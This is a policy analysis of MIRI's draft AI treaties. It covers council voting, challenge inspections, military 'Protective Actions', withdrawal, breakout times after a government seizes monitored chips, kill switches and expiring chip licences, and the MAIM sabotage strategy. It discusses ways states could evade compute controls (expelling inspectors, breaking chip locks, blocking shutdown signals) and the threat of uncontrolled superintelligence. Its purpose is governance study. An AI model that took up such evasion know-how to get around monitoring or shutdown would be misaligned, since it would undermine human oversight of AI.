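Other proposals contain less detail on voting. Miotti's compute-cap treaty does not specify how states would vote on the limits at their yearly conferences. It would take effect 60 days after a second state ratified it, so any two countries could bring it into force, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications.

The treaty's parties promise to negotiate an agency that would enforce the ban, do its own research on powerful AI, and adjust the limits. The agency could also lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The people who most wanted to build these systems would therefore help judge whether it was safe to start. A separate council could check their judgement, but the treaty does not create one.

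*A Narrow Path* includes an international research body called GUARD. According to the commentary *Local Detours on A Narrow Path*, the plan leaves international coordination to its later phases. In an emergency, cloud companies or developers would have to shut a model down. A LessWrong reader doubted that they would do so quickly, because it would cost them money. He suggested that the regulator control the shutdown switch, and that companies sue for damages if the regulator used it needlessly.

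The planners of 1946 and 1947 also put off the question. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report described in detail what the Atomic Development Authority would own and do, but did not settle the size of its board or how the board would vote. Baruch left the Authority's powers and limits to a future charter, and his objection to the veto was about punishing violators. Gromyko's proposal of June 1947 placed the International Control Commission within the framework of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and left the commission's membership to a later convention. MIRI's draft goes further on this point than any of these plans.

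### Approving a challenge inspection

MIRI's drafts model their challenge inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), but the council must vote to approve an inspection rather than to stop one. Under the CWC, an inspection requested by a member goes ahead unless three quarters of all 41 council members (31 votes) vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. Approval would take a majority of the 15 council members under MIRI's September draft and the agreement of both governments under its November draft. Neither draft bars the suspected country from voting.

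Suppose Norway reports a hidden chip cluster in another country, and the council is evenly divided on whether to inspect it. Under the CWC, the inspection would go ahead with 20 members for it and 20 against. The inspection would be blocked by a vote of 7 to 7 with one abstention in the September council, or by a vote of 1 to 1 in the November council.

Scher and colleagues call these inspections critical but do not explain in their notes why they changed the rule. They may have wanted to prevent abuse, since data centers hold commercial and military secrets and a hostile government could ask for one visit after another. But the drafts already guard against this by limiting the number of inspections each year and requiring both sides to accept the inspectors. Requiring approval as well gives a suspect several ways to avoid a visit.

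Making inspections easy to approve does not ensure that anyone will request them, however. In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no member asked for a challenge inspection. A government that makes an accusation may have to reveal how it knows, and it will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing.

Under the November procedure, the two powers could approve an inspection in minutes if they agreed, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. Under the CWC, a host can delay entry for up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country.

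If a council of two adopted the CWC's three-quarters rule, both governments would have to object to stop an inspection, because one vote is only half. Either could then send inspectors to any member's territory, including the other's. This would make cheating much harder, but Washington and Beijing would probably be much less willing to sign the treaty.

### What smaller states would gain and lose

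Under the November draft, a country outside the council could ask for inspections, raise disputes and recommend amendments. It would also send a representative to the CTB's Research Controls division, which interprets the limits on research. The draft sets no voting rule for these representatives, and either power could veto the result. The country would mainly gain safety from superintelligence built by others, if the treaty worked, and perhaps access to AI services.

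Many governments would find this hard to defend at home. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, an opinion article on the National University of Singapore's website, calls for an international AI agency, arguing that a handful of companies or a few powerful states should not decide the technology's direction. The November council would let a few powerful states do so. India refused to join the NPT because it considered the treaty discriminatory, even though the NPT relies on an agency whose Board includes states without nuclear weapons.

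Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* finds a similar trade-off for an international AI project. A project run by a smaller coalition would be more feasible than one led by the United Nations and less exposed to deadlock in the Security Council, but it would have less legitimacy and be less likely to include China. MIRI's coalition includes China from the start, so it avoids the last problem, but it would still have less legitimacy.

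The treaty would depend on smaller states more than its voting rules suggest. Its drafters estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would reach today's frontier in a couple of years. They hope most states will join once they understand the risk, and they would sanction some of those that don't. Sanctions might persuade a country with few chips to join, but they would be a poor way to gain the cooperation of the Netherlands or South Korea, whose factories the inspectors would have to enter every day.

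As a compromise, the treaty could let the two powers tighten the limits by themselves but require a vote of all members to loosen them. This would protect smaller states against the danger they have most reason to fear, that the two powers agree to resume the race. It would not slow the council in an emergency, because loosening a limit is never urgent.

### Taiwan

Taiwan probably would not get a seat on either council because its status is disputed, but it could not stay outside the treaty. If the council treated it as an outsider, TSMC could no longer get new chipmaking machines, and most of the world would lose its supply of AI chips.

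Scher and colleagues would copy Taiwan's arrangement with the IAEA. Taiwan would declare itself bound by the chip agreement and accept routine and challenge inspections.

The comparison with Taiwan's nuclear plants is weaker than it looks, because the inspectors who visit those plants work for the IAEA, while inspectors under the November draft would come from member states. The Chinese government, which claims Taiwan as its territory, would receive detailed records of the island's most important industry and might have officials inside Taiwanese factories. The draft also requires the host "nation" to open a suspected site within 24 hours, and Beijing and Taipei would disagree about which nation that was. China could veto any wording that favoured Taipei.

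The September draft would have been easier for Taiwan to accept, because ISIA's own staff would have done the inspecting and China would have had one vote in fifteen. The World Trade Organization admitted Taiwan in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", a name that avoids the question of statehood. A similar name could let Taiwan join the AI treaty, but under the November rules it would still have no vote on the inspection of its own factories.

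## Could a great power block action against its own violation?

The American board that designed the Atomic Development Authority in 1946 did not specify what would happen to a country that broke the rules. It left this out to avoid suggesting that it distrusted the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy. Bernard Baruch thought peace would not last without punishments, and gave them a prominent place in the plan he presented to the United Nations that June. MIRI's draft treaty addresses the same problem in Article XI, on disputes, and Article XII, on the use of force.

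### Baruch's penalties

Baruch wanted governments to fix penalties in advance for five offences:

- illegally possessing or using an atomic bomb;
- illegally possessing or separating material suitable for a bomb;
- seizing a plant that the Authority owned or licensed;
- wilfully interfering with the Authority's work;
- setting up or running a dangerous project without a licence or in breach of one.

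He left the negotiators to decide the penalties and asked only that punishment be as immediate and certain as possible. He also suggested holding individuals responsible, as the Allies were then doing at Nuremberg.

Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a country only if all five permanent members agreed, so any of the five could block its own punishment. Baruch wanted to remove the veto only for atomic violations. A simple majority would have decided those cases instead, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

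Baruch's main argument was that a violation could leave no time for a long debate about how to respond. In the speech, which Atomic Archive reproduces, he estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, while one that seized one of the Authority's plants might need only twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret. The shorter time was partly a result of the American plan itself, which would spread such plants among several countries.

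On 20 June, a reporter asked President Truman whether he supported the provisions on the veto, and he replied that he endorsed everything in the proposal, according to a transcript from the Truman Library (1946). The UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted the rule against such vetoes in December. Its recommendations, held by the National Library of New Zealand, would have required the control agency to report serious violations at once to the treaty's members, the General Assembly and the Security Council. No veto could then protect a wilful violator. The majority argued that the penalties would be useless if a state could sign the treaty voluntarily and then veto its own punishment.

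### Objections in Washington and Moscow

Some American officials thought Baruch had raised the subject too soon. Doyle (1946), in *Memorandum*, advised Dean Acheson that the talks should cover only what an international authority would do and that it was unwise to move on to enforcement yet.

Acheson objected in his memoirs, *Present at the Creation*, that only the United States could have punished the Soviet Union swiftly, so Moscow would take the clause as an American threat of war backed by the United Nations. A different voting rule would not have changed this. Even if a majority voted to punish a great power, some other country would have to carry out the punishment, and the great power could fight back. A veto in the Security Council would also not stop countries that were willing to fight.

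In the autumn of 1946 Acheson also insisted on a clear distinction between enforcement and inspection, according to Ross's *Memorandum of Conversation*. The distinction matters because inspectors can warn other governments about a violation even if those governments have never agreed on a penalty. In a related criticism of Baruch, Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles* argued that a country immoral enough to commit a major violation would probably refuse its punishment too, whatever it had signed.

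There was also doubt that Americans would act. In *Memorandum of Conversation*, Hancock described an April 1946 talk between members of Baruch's team and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who expected the American people to respond quickly if another country broke the agreement. But Hancock wrote that everyone had known Germany and Japan were rearming before the war, yet other countries had not prepared, and he doubted that the United States would have fought even with official proof. He called this "the crux of the issue before us".

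The Soviet government relied on the veto because it was usually outnumbered in the Security Council. Gromyko objected to losing it within five days of Baruch's speech, and he was still objecting on the day of the December vote, according to the press report that Columbia Journalism School reproduces. He had practical grounds, because Baruch's list of offences went well beyond making bombs. "Willful interference", for example, could cover a quarrel over whether a foreign geologist might enter a military district. Without the veto, a majority friendly to the United States would have decided such cases.

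### China accuses the United States

Suppose a whistleblower gives China documents about a secret American data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and satellite images support the story. The documents describe a training run far above the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Neither of MIRI's drafts sets out every step that would follow, so some of the outcome depends on how one reads the text.

In both drafts, the process starts with a complaint under Article XI. China notifies the United States and informs the Director-General and the Executive Council. The United States must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. On the assumptions behind the drafters' timetable for monitoring, the data center could perform about 4.3 × 10²⁵ operations in those five days, more than forty times the limit. Nobody knows how many operations a dangerous model would need. If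 it needed 10²⁷, the run would last almost four months and five days would matter much less.

China can request a challenge inspection under Article X without waiting for the explanation. Under the September draft, the inspection would go ahead if a majority of the 15-member council approved it, and the United States would have one vote. But the inspected country must also accept the inspectors, and the draft does not say what happens if a government suddenly rejects everyone on its approved list. The United States might therefore be able to delay an inspection it had failed to vote down.

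Under the November draft, the United States could simply refuse its consent.

The next step would be a finding that the United States had broken the treaty. Article XI gives this decision to the council without a voting rule of its own, so the general rules in Article III apply. In the September text, China could win by a simple majority, with seven other votes, and the council could then:

- order extra monitoring or restrictions;
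- require the United States to give up AI hardware;
- call for sanctions;
- recommend that members take Protective Actions, which can include military force.

The November rule is harder to interpret because Scher and colleagues require consensus for all "proactive" decisions of the council without defining the word. A finding of violation most naturally counts as proactive, since it can lead to sanctions, and in that case the United States could block it. One could also argue that a finding is not proactive because it only responds to a past event. That reading would make no difference in a council of two, where a majority also requires both members. It could matter if the council grew to five, because three members might then be able to find a fourth in violation.

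The United States could also veto any order from the CTB to pause the training run or switch the chips off. China would at least keep its access to the CTB's information.

Taking away the accused country's vote, as Baruch wanted, would not work in the November council. If the United States were accused and lost its vote, China would be both accuser and sole judge. A fair ruling would need a third party, but the draft does not provide one. The two founding members could still find any other country in violation, so the veto would protect them but not France or India.

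### Acting without the council

Under Article XII of both drafts, any member with "credible evidence" that a state is developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or imminently intends to, may take Protective Actions without the council's permission. These range from sabotage by computer to seizing chip clusters and bombing data centers. Nobody else has to confirm that the member's evidence is credible. On this reading, the treaty would allow China to attack the American site before the council had discussed it.

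The attack must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies and time-sensitive situations, China must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, where the United States would veto any action. China could also skip these measures by arguing that a training run is always time-sensitive because it may finish within days.

Read literally, Article IV might even require a member to attack. A member that discovers a training run above the limits, by its own verification efforts or otherwise, must report the run and halt it. The drafters presumably meant runs on the member's own territory, but the clause is not limited to those.

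Scher and colleagues set short deadlines in Article XI in the hope that governments will wait for a ruling before they use force. The September draft gives China some reason to wait, since a majority might find in its favour and other countries might then join it in imposing sanctions. Under the November draft, China would know from the start that the United States could block a ruling. China would have to choose between accepting the violation and acting alone, so the American veto would make a unilateral attack more likely.

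The council reviews each Protective Action afterwards. If it finds that an attack was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it can use the same measures against the attacker as against the original violator. Under the September draft, which is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the council would also report its review to the conference of all members. China could not block an adverse finding there if a majority supported it, but it could under the November rules.

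| Step | September 2025 draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the American site | A majority decides | The United States can block it |
| Finding the United States in violation | A majority decides | The United States can block it, on the most natural reading |
| Chinese attack before any finding | Permitted on credible evidence | Permitted on credible evidence |
| Finding that the attack was unjustified | A majority decides | China can block it, on the same reading |
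| Certifying that the threat is over | ISIA decides | The coalition decides, and China could probably block it |

The last row matters because an attack must stop once the coalition certifies that the prohibited work has ended. If China vetoed the certificate, it could claim the threat continued and keep attacking until the United States surrendered or destroyed the equipment, or until China itself was satisfied.

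Members also promise not to retaliate against Protective Actions that meet the treaty's conditions, and not to treat them as aggression. If the council could not agree whether China's attack met those conditions, each government would decide for itself. The United States would almost certainly decide that it did not, and would consider itself free to retaliate. Acheson's objection to Baruch applies here too. The voting rules might settle who was legally right, but they would not prevent a war between two nuclear powers.

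### Does self-defence cover a training run?

Article XII relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves every state's "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The drafters argue that superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone, and that defence against it may have to be pre-emptive because the threat is so large and fast. The majority in the UN Atomic Energy Commission made a similar point in its 1946 report, noting that an atomic violation might be grave enough to trigger the right of self-defence under Article 51.

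Lawyers have never agreed on how early the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter begins. Some take the words "if an armed attack occurs" literally and allow force only once an attack has started. Others think a state may strike first if an attack is imminent, because the word "inherent" preserves an older rule. That rule dates from a dispute over the *Caroline*, a steamer that British forces destroyed in American waters in 1837. Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, maintained that such an act was justified only if the need for self-defence was "instant, overwhelming" and left no time for deliberation.

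The American government went further in its National Security Strategy of 2002 and claimed a right to act against dangers that were still developing. A panel of experts appointed by the UN Secretary-General rejected that claim in 2004. The panel accepted force against an imminent attack but wanted the Security Council to decide about more distant threats. The Security Council had already unanimously condemned Israel's attack on an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

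The MIRI clause would be hard to defend on either of the narrower views. It requires some acts to be imminent, but those acts are work on superintelligence, not attacks. Some lawyers argue that a threat counts as imminent when the victim is about to lose its last chance to stop it. That helps the drafters, who believe nobody could stop a superintelligence once it existed. But the argument still works only if somebody is going to attack. In the case the drafters fear most, the government running the project would have no hostile plan, and the harm would come from a machine it had failed to control.

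A plea of necessity fits that case better. In 1967 Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker stranded off Cornwall outside British territorial waters, to burn the oil before it reached the coast. Legal scholars often cite the bombing as an example of a state breaking an ordinary rule to prevent a grave and imminent danger. But the ship was an abandoned wreck, and as the law is usually stated, necessity does not excuse aggression against another state.

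Consent might provide a firmer basis. By joining the treaty, the United States would accept Article XII in advance, including its promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression. A treaty cannot normally impose duties on countries that never joined. The legal case for an attack would be stronger against a member such as the United States than against a small non-member, although attacking the small country would be much less likely to start a world war. Even between members, lawyers would dispute whether a state can agree in advance to an attack that it later opposes.

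Scher and colleagues also cite Chapter VII of the UN Charter as a precedent for protective action. That chapter gives powers to the Security Council, where any of five countries can veto action, so it is poor support for a clause that lets one country act alone. Their examples of strikes and sabotage show that states have used force against weapons programmes, but that does not make those acts lawful.

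### Would the clause deter or invite abuse?

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement could leave the threat of force unstated, as similar treaties often do. They state it because they consider deterrence essential to the plan and expect a clear threat to deter better than a vague one. They aim it particularly at governments that wrongly believe a superintelligence would benefit them. The risk of losing their data centers might deter such governments even though they would not fear the technology itself.

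A written clause can also prevent some miscalculation. If a treaty only mentions "serious consequences", a government might start a secret project believing that nobody would do more than complain. Article XII names the possible consequences, so a government could not claim surprise.

But the clause permits force without obliging anyone to use it, so Hancock's doubt about the Americans of 1946 still applies. A country that depended on trade with the violator, or feared its missiles, could have good evidence of a violation and do nothing. The clause would probably frighten small states more than it would frighten the two powers best able to build a superintelligence.

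The risk of abuse comes partly from how easily the conditions for using force could be met. If a university secretly trained a model with 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, it would exceed the limit by 10 percent, and a hostile government could cite the treaty's presumption that such training aims at superintelligence. Yet some widely used models from 2025 took several times as many operations to train. Bombing the university would hardly be proportionate, but the attacking government would initially judge that for itself.

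A government might also want to destroy a rival's chips because data centers support banks, armies and scientific research. Destroying them would give the attacker an advantage even if its accusation later proved false.

Several provisions of the draft treaty are meant to limit such abuse. The treaty forbids permanent occupation and the use of Protective Actions as a pretext for regime change, seizing territory or taking resources. The attacker must publish a statement that gives its purpose, targets and conditions for stopping, and promises to stop when those conditions are met. The attacker must also limit harm to civilians where practical. Under Article XI, other members can file a complaint about misuse.

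Some of these safeguards are weak. The attacker may delay its statement for security reasons, and the statement need not include evidence. The limit on civilian harm is "subject to mission requirements", which leaves much to the judgment of the attacker's commanders. The draft forbids permanent occupation but not temporary occupation, and it sets no deadline for soldiers to leave.

A clause in the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee for Cyprus shows how limits on the purpose of intervention can fail. If Britain, Greece and Turkey could not act together, each could act alone, but only to restore the order the treaty had established. Turkey relied on the clause when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by the military government in Greece, and its troops are still in the north of the island.

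The drafters could reduce the risk of abuse by requiring the attacker to show its evidence to an independent panel, with members chosen in advance from countries allied to neither the United States nor China. If a training run was likely to last months, the panel could report before anyone used force. In an emergency, it could examine the evidence within days of the attack. The two powers could not veto its report, though either could ignore it.

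## What if a state seized its chips or left the treaty?

A data center under international monitoring is still on some country's territory. That country's government could send soldiers to expel the inspectors and restart the machines, or leave the treaty and claim that the rules no longer applied. The planners of 1946 had the same problem with atomic plants. International ownership would not have solved it, because an army can seize a plant no matter who owns it.

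### Spreading the plants

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* anticipated that a country might one day seize the Authority's plants. It recommended that the Authority's charter include a plan for distributing plants, reactors and stockpiles so that no country had much more on its soil than its rivals. The United Nations might post guards, but the report said they could be "little more than a token" against the host's army. The main protection was that other countries would have similar plants. If the Soviet Union seized the reactors on its territory, the United States could take over those on American territory and start making bombs at about the same time.

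Strategy therefore came before economics, and a country could not get a dangerous plant just because it was short of electricity. But once the Authority had decided to put a plant in a country, that country could choose the site and decide how to distribute the power.

The board also wanted to give other countries time to respond. The Authority would keep its stocks of bomb material as small as it sensibly could, and dilute or denature them where practical. A country that seized a plant would then need "a year or more" to make enough bombs to affect the outcome of a war, and the seizure itself would be a clear sign of warlike intent.

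This balance would have taken years to create. Until the Authority built plants abroad, the only large ones would have been in the United States, and the board acknowledged that other countries' security would depend on American good intentions or on secret programmes of their own. Even a finished balance would not have prevented an arms race after a seizure, though it would have given the other countries with plants an equal start.

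An equal start would be much less useful under a chip treaty. If China seized its data centers and the United States responded by training a superintelligence, there would be two dangerous projects instead of one. The threat of this response might deter a Chinese government that only wanted an advantage, but MIRI fears the superintelligence more than the country that builds it. Its draft treaties have no plan for balancing chips among countries. Other governments would have to stop the first project, so they would need to know how much time they had.

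### How long would other governments have?

A government that seized a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could pass the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 2.8 hours. This assumes, as the drafters usually do, that the chips use 8-bit numbers and do useful work half the time, which gives 9.9 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. Epoch AI has estimated that Grok 4, a model the American company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The seized site would reach that figure in 58 days.

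| Capacity of the seized site, in H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 1.6 years |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 58 days |
| 760,000 (about the size of Meta's Prometheus) | 22 minutes | 7.7 days |

None of these times is an estimate of when a superintelligence would appear. Grok 4 was not one, and Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities. If a superintelligence took a hundred times as much computation as Grok 4, the site in the example would need 16 years. If it depended on a new idea, computation alone would not be enough. A government could need far less computation if it started from an existing model or used better methods that its scientists had developed in secret.

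A real project would also lose time before the training began. Its engineers would have to prepare the data, fix faults and replace any slow cables that inspectors had fitted between the chips. The government could do some of this work before it expelled the inspectors, but they could make that harder by keeping fast network equipment out of the monitored sites.

Even with these delays, the warning could be much shorter than the year or more the board expected in 1946. The board's estimate also included the time to make many bombs, whereas the drafters think even one superintelligence would be too dangerous.

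Scher and colleagues argue that consolidation limits breakout because other countries can more easily watch and disable chips in a few known places, which may deter a government from trying. But consolidation also makes the chips more useful to whoever seizes them. If 2,000 owners with 50 chips each had to move them into one building, the government could seize all 100,000 there instead of collecting them from all over the country.

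A government planning a seizure would have reason to prefer a data center in a crowded suburb, where other countries would hesitate to bomb it. The drafters chose not to require that data centers be far from cities, because many are already near cities and because they think a data center can probably be shut down without much harm to its surroundings. They mention elsewhere that some sites might eventually have to move away from populated areas.

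### Leaving with notice

Article XV of the November draft allows a country to withdraw, with 12 months' notice, if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The Chemical Weapons Convention has almost the same wording but requires 90 days' notice, and the Outer Space Treaty requires a year.

During those 12 months, the country must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to train or run dangerous AI after leaving. It must either move all its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking machines abroad, to a place under control approved by the Executive Council, or permanently disable them. After it leaves, other countries may still use force against it if they have credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence.

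The September draft on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies has the same exit terms in *Article XV*, except that ISIA would approve the new arrangements for controlling the chips. The November version leaves a gap, because the United States would keep its veto on the council for a year after giving notice and could block any destination for its chips that it disliked. The treaty would then require it to destroy the chips, but it might instead claim that the council had given it nowhere to send them.

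The one-year notice period is useful only if the country keeps cooperating. If it expelled the inspectors on the first day, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁷ operations that year, six times as many as it took to train Grok 4. But expelling the inspectors would break the treaty immediately, so other governments could respond before the year ended.

North Korea's departure from the NPT shows what can happen under weaker terms. At the end of 2002 it expelled the IAEA's inspectors, who had been guarding about 8,000 used fuel rods that contained enough plutonium for several bombs. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal. The NPT requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed that it owed only one more day, because it had suspended its 1993 notice a day before that withdrawal would have taken effect. Nothing in the treaty obliged it to surrender the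 rods or its reactor. It tested its first bomb in October 2006.

Under a rule like Article XV, North Korea would have had to send the fuel rods abroad. It would probably have refused, but that would have been a clear violation, so governments could not have argued about whether it was entitled to keep the material. Governments had almost four years to respond and still did not prevent the nuclear test, and they might have only months if a state seized its chips.

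Scher and colleagues cite the UN Security Council's sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test as a precedent for acting against a country that has left a treaty. The precedent reasonably supports sanctions, but it does not show that a treaty can authorize its members to attack a former member.

The drafters also expect fewer countries to want to leave. On the same website, *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* points out that even North Korea has never used its bombs against its enemies, because its leaders know that nobody wins a nuclear war. In his 2025 talk, Scher said that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would kill its builder too. The North Korean case only partly supports the drafters' expectation. A bomb can protect a government without being used, so North Korea gained something by breaking the rules. A leader who accepted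 Scher's argument would expect to gain nothing from a superintelligence, but the treaty also has to restrain leaders who don't accept it and might expect to gain more from a superintelligence than from any number of bombs.

A government might also leave out of fear. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders may have to weigh the risk that a secret project elsewhere builds a superintelligence despite the agreement against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building one themselves. If the United States suspected a hidden Chinese site and could not get an inspection, it might give notice of withdrawal, and China might then follow. Better inspections would reduce this danger more than harsher exit terms.

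### Limiting the supply of chips

The November draft would let the Executive Council cap the number of AI chips made worldwide each year. Owners could replace old chips and expand modestly for approved uses, but no country could build up a large stock and then leave. The draft sets no figure for the cap. If chips last five years, replacing a world stock of 15 million H100-equivalents would take about 3 million a year.

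A cap can keep breakout from getting faster but cannot make it slow, because the site in the example would hold less than 1 percent of the chips that already exist. The cap would also have to limit computing capacity, since a limit on the number of chips alone would let manufacturers make more powerful ones. The restrictions on chip design would partly prevent this.

The coalition could also stop supplying a country that left. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a halt can work without every country if the coalition controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. If the departing country had no chip factories, its chips would wear out after a few years. That would weaken a long project but come far too late to stop one that needed 58 days. And if the United States or China left, the coalition would lose a large part of the industry it needs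 to apply this pressure.

### Switches, licences and foreign sites

Scher and colleagues describe three stronger devices that governments could add, but leave them out of their exit terms because they prefer minimal deterrence.

Under one proposal, American and Chinese officials would install shutdown switches inside each other's large clusters, so that either country could permanently disable the other's chips. Unlike the remote deactivation already in the draft treaty, using the switches would not need the other government's consent.

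Switches that could destroy the chips remotely would allow a response within minutes and without bombs. They would also allow either government to destroy much of the other's computing in a trade dispute or at the start of a war, and each might want to act first for fear of losing its own. A false alarm or a hacker could cause the same damage. A government that seized a site would also have physical access to the switches there, and could try to remove them or block the signal.

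Like the chips in the Compute Pause Button plan, new AI chips would have built-in locks that stopped them when their licences ran out, but several countries would have to approve each renewal. Because the chips would stop unless renewed, a cheat could not keep them running by blocking a signal. The longer the licence, the more computing a government could do with seized chips. If 100,000 H100-equivalents had just received a new 30-day licence, they could perform 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations before it expired, about half the number used to train Grok 4. With a one-day licence, they could perform 8.6 × 10²⁴, still more than eight times the treaty's limit.

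Short licenses could stop a very large training run if the locks on the chips worked. A government that held the chips and had good engineers would try to break the locks, and no existing chip has a lock that the drafters would trust against such an attempt. Older chips would also need retrofitting. Honest users would depend on every country that had to approve the license. If China withheld approval during a tariff dispute, data centers that served American hospitals would stop.

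The United States and China could move their most important AI infrastructure to other countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner left the treaty. This needs no new kind of chip and is much closer to true custody than the rest of the draft. The 1946 plan would have placed atomic plants in each major power's territory to keep a balance among them. Under this arrangement, a power that left would have few large sites at home to seize.

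But the host could seize the chips instead, so it would have to be a country that both powers trusted and that had little ability to train a large model itself. It would also need a lot of electricity. A weak host might give in if a great power demanded its chips back, and neither power's military is likely to keep its secret work in another country.

Of the three, foreign sites offer the most protection with current technology, so the two powers would probably resist them most. Expiring licences look more promising in the long run, because they would work wherever the chips were and would not let one government disable another's entire stock. Mutual switches would be dangerous in the very crises when someone might want to use them.

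### Destroying the chips

Governments could gain a decade or more of warning by destroying the chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues are not convinced that this is worth losing all AI chips, because they think inspectors can track chips and verify their use.

Destroying only some of the chips would achieve little. On the assumptions used above, a country could match Grok 4's training run in one year with 16,000 H100-equivalents, or in ten years with 1,600. To guarantee ten years' warning, governments would have to leave each country with no more than 1,600, about 0.01 percent of the present world stock, which would mean ending most of the AI services people now use.

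Hidden chips would also shorten the warning. A government that secretly kept a thousandth of the world's stock could match Grok 4's training run in about 13 months, no matter how many declared chips the others had destroyed. To be confident that nobody had done this, the others would need the same searches and inspections as under the MIRI draft. The longer warning would also depend on the ban on research.

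A slower alternative is to stop making new AI chips and let the old ones wear out. The drafters mention such a ban for use if inspectors cannot monitor the factories or prevent smuggling. People would keep their current services for a few years, and the warning time would grow as the stock of chips shrank. Inspectors would still have to visit the factories to check that they were making no AI chips. Governments could also reverse the ban unless they had dismantled the factories.

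## Could the threat of sabotage replace a treaty?

All of these measures depend on governments signing a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that great powers may restrain each other without a treaty, because each can sabotage the others' AI projects. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which prepares data for AI companies.

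Hendrycks and colleagues start from the position of a state that is falling behind. A rival that builds a superintelligence could use it to dominate every other country, or could lose control of it, in which case everyone may die. The weaker state therefore has a strong reason to disable the project before it succeeds, and a government that expects sabotage has less reason to start one. They claim that the leading AI powers are already in this position, since AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

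The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, under which a nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to destroy the attacker in response. Under MAIM, a state would strike first, against a project that looked dangerous. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

Critics disagree about how seriously to take the idea. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites it as an example of the hype about military AI. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, complain that the paper proposing it mixes a prediction with a recommendation.

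Delaney's December 2025 review, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, treats the two separately and puts numbers on the prediction. He assumes that the United States leads and China is the saboteur. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that its attacks will delay American development by at least six months. If they do, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 percent. These are personal estimates, and small changes to them alter the result considerably. Raising each by ten points gives 39 percent, and lowering each by ten gives 15 percent. Six months is also far shorter than the decades that MIRI's drafters want.

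### From espionage to open attack

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalating measures. A state would begin by spying on its rival's AI projects. It could then sabotage them covertly, launch open cyberattacks on them, and bomb the data centers. At the top of the ladder, it would threaten targets unrelated to AI. Starting low gives the rival several chances to back down and lets the state find out whether the milder measures are enough.

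They also want to make the standoff less dangerous. Governments would tell each other in advance which projects they considered threatening and how they might respond. They would build data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, without heavily fortifying them. Later they could add inspections, partly done by AI, and joint off-switches.

Deterrence is one of three parts of the strategy. The second, nonproliferation, means keeping dangerous AI and the chips behind it away from terrorists and other rogue actors. The third, competitiveness, means using AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces. A government following this strategy would therefore track chips, as MIRI's drafters want, but would also encourage its companies to develop better AI.

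### Can a rival see the danger in time?

A threat deters only if the state making it can tell when to carry it out. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the strategy against seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds it weakest on this point. Its author, David Abecassis, later helped write the November draft treaty, but the essay is part of a series that is not presented as the view of all of MIRI.

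Satellites can find a large data center, but they cannot show how capable its models are. Even the developers cannot reliably predict a model's capabilities, and they can improve it considerably after its main training. A foreign government would have to rely on stolen documents and intercepted messages to judge the danger. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers might spread their work over many sites or put it underground.

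Hendrycks and Khoja reply that modern data centers are too large and give off too much heat to hide underground easily, and that security at most AI companies is so poor that foreign intelligence services can see a great deal. This is a fair answer for now, but it makes the strategy depend on weak security, which is hard to reconcile with their wish to keep terrorists from stealing AI models. Delaney points out that someone who favours MAIM should therefore not want companies to reach the highest level of computer security. A company could perhaps keep out terrorists while a great power still got in, but nobody can set security precisely enough to guarantee both.

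Inspections would give better information, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade governments to accept them. The MIRI essay calls this circular, because a state needs that information before it can make a precise threat. Ordinary espionage provides some information, though, so the reasoning isn't completely circular. A state could also threaten something unrelated to AI until its rival admitted inspectors, but the rival might treat that as blackmail.

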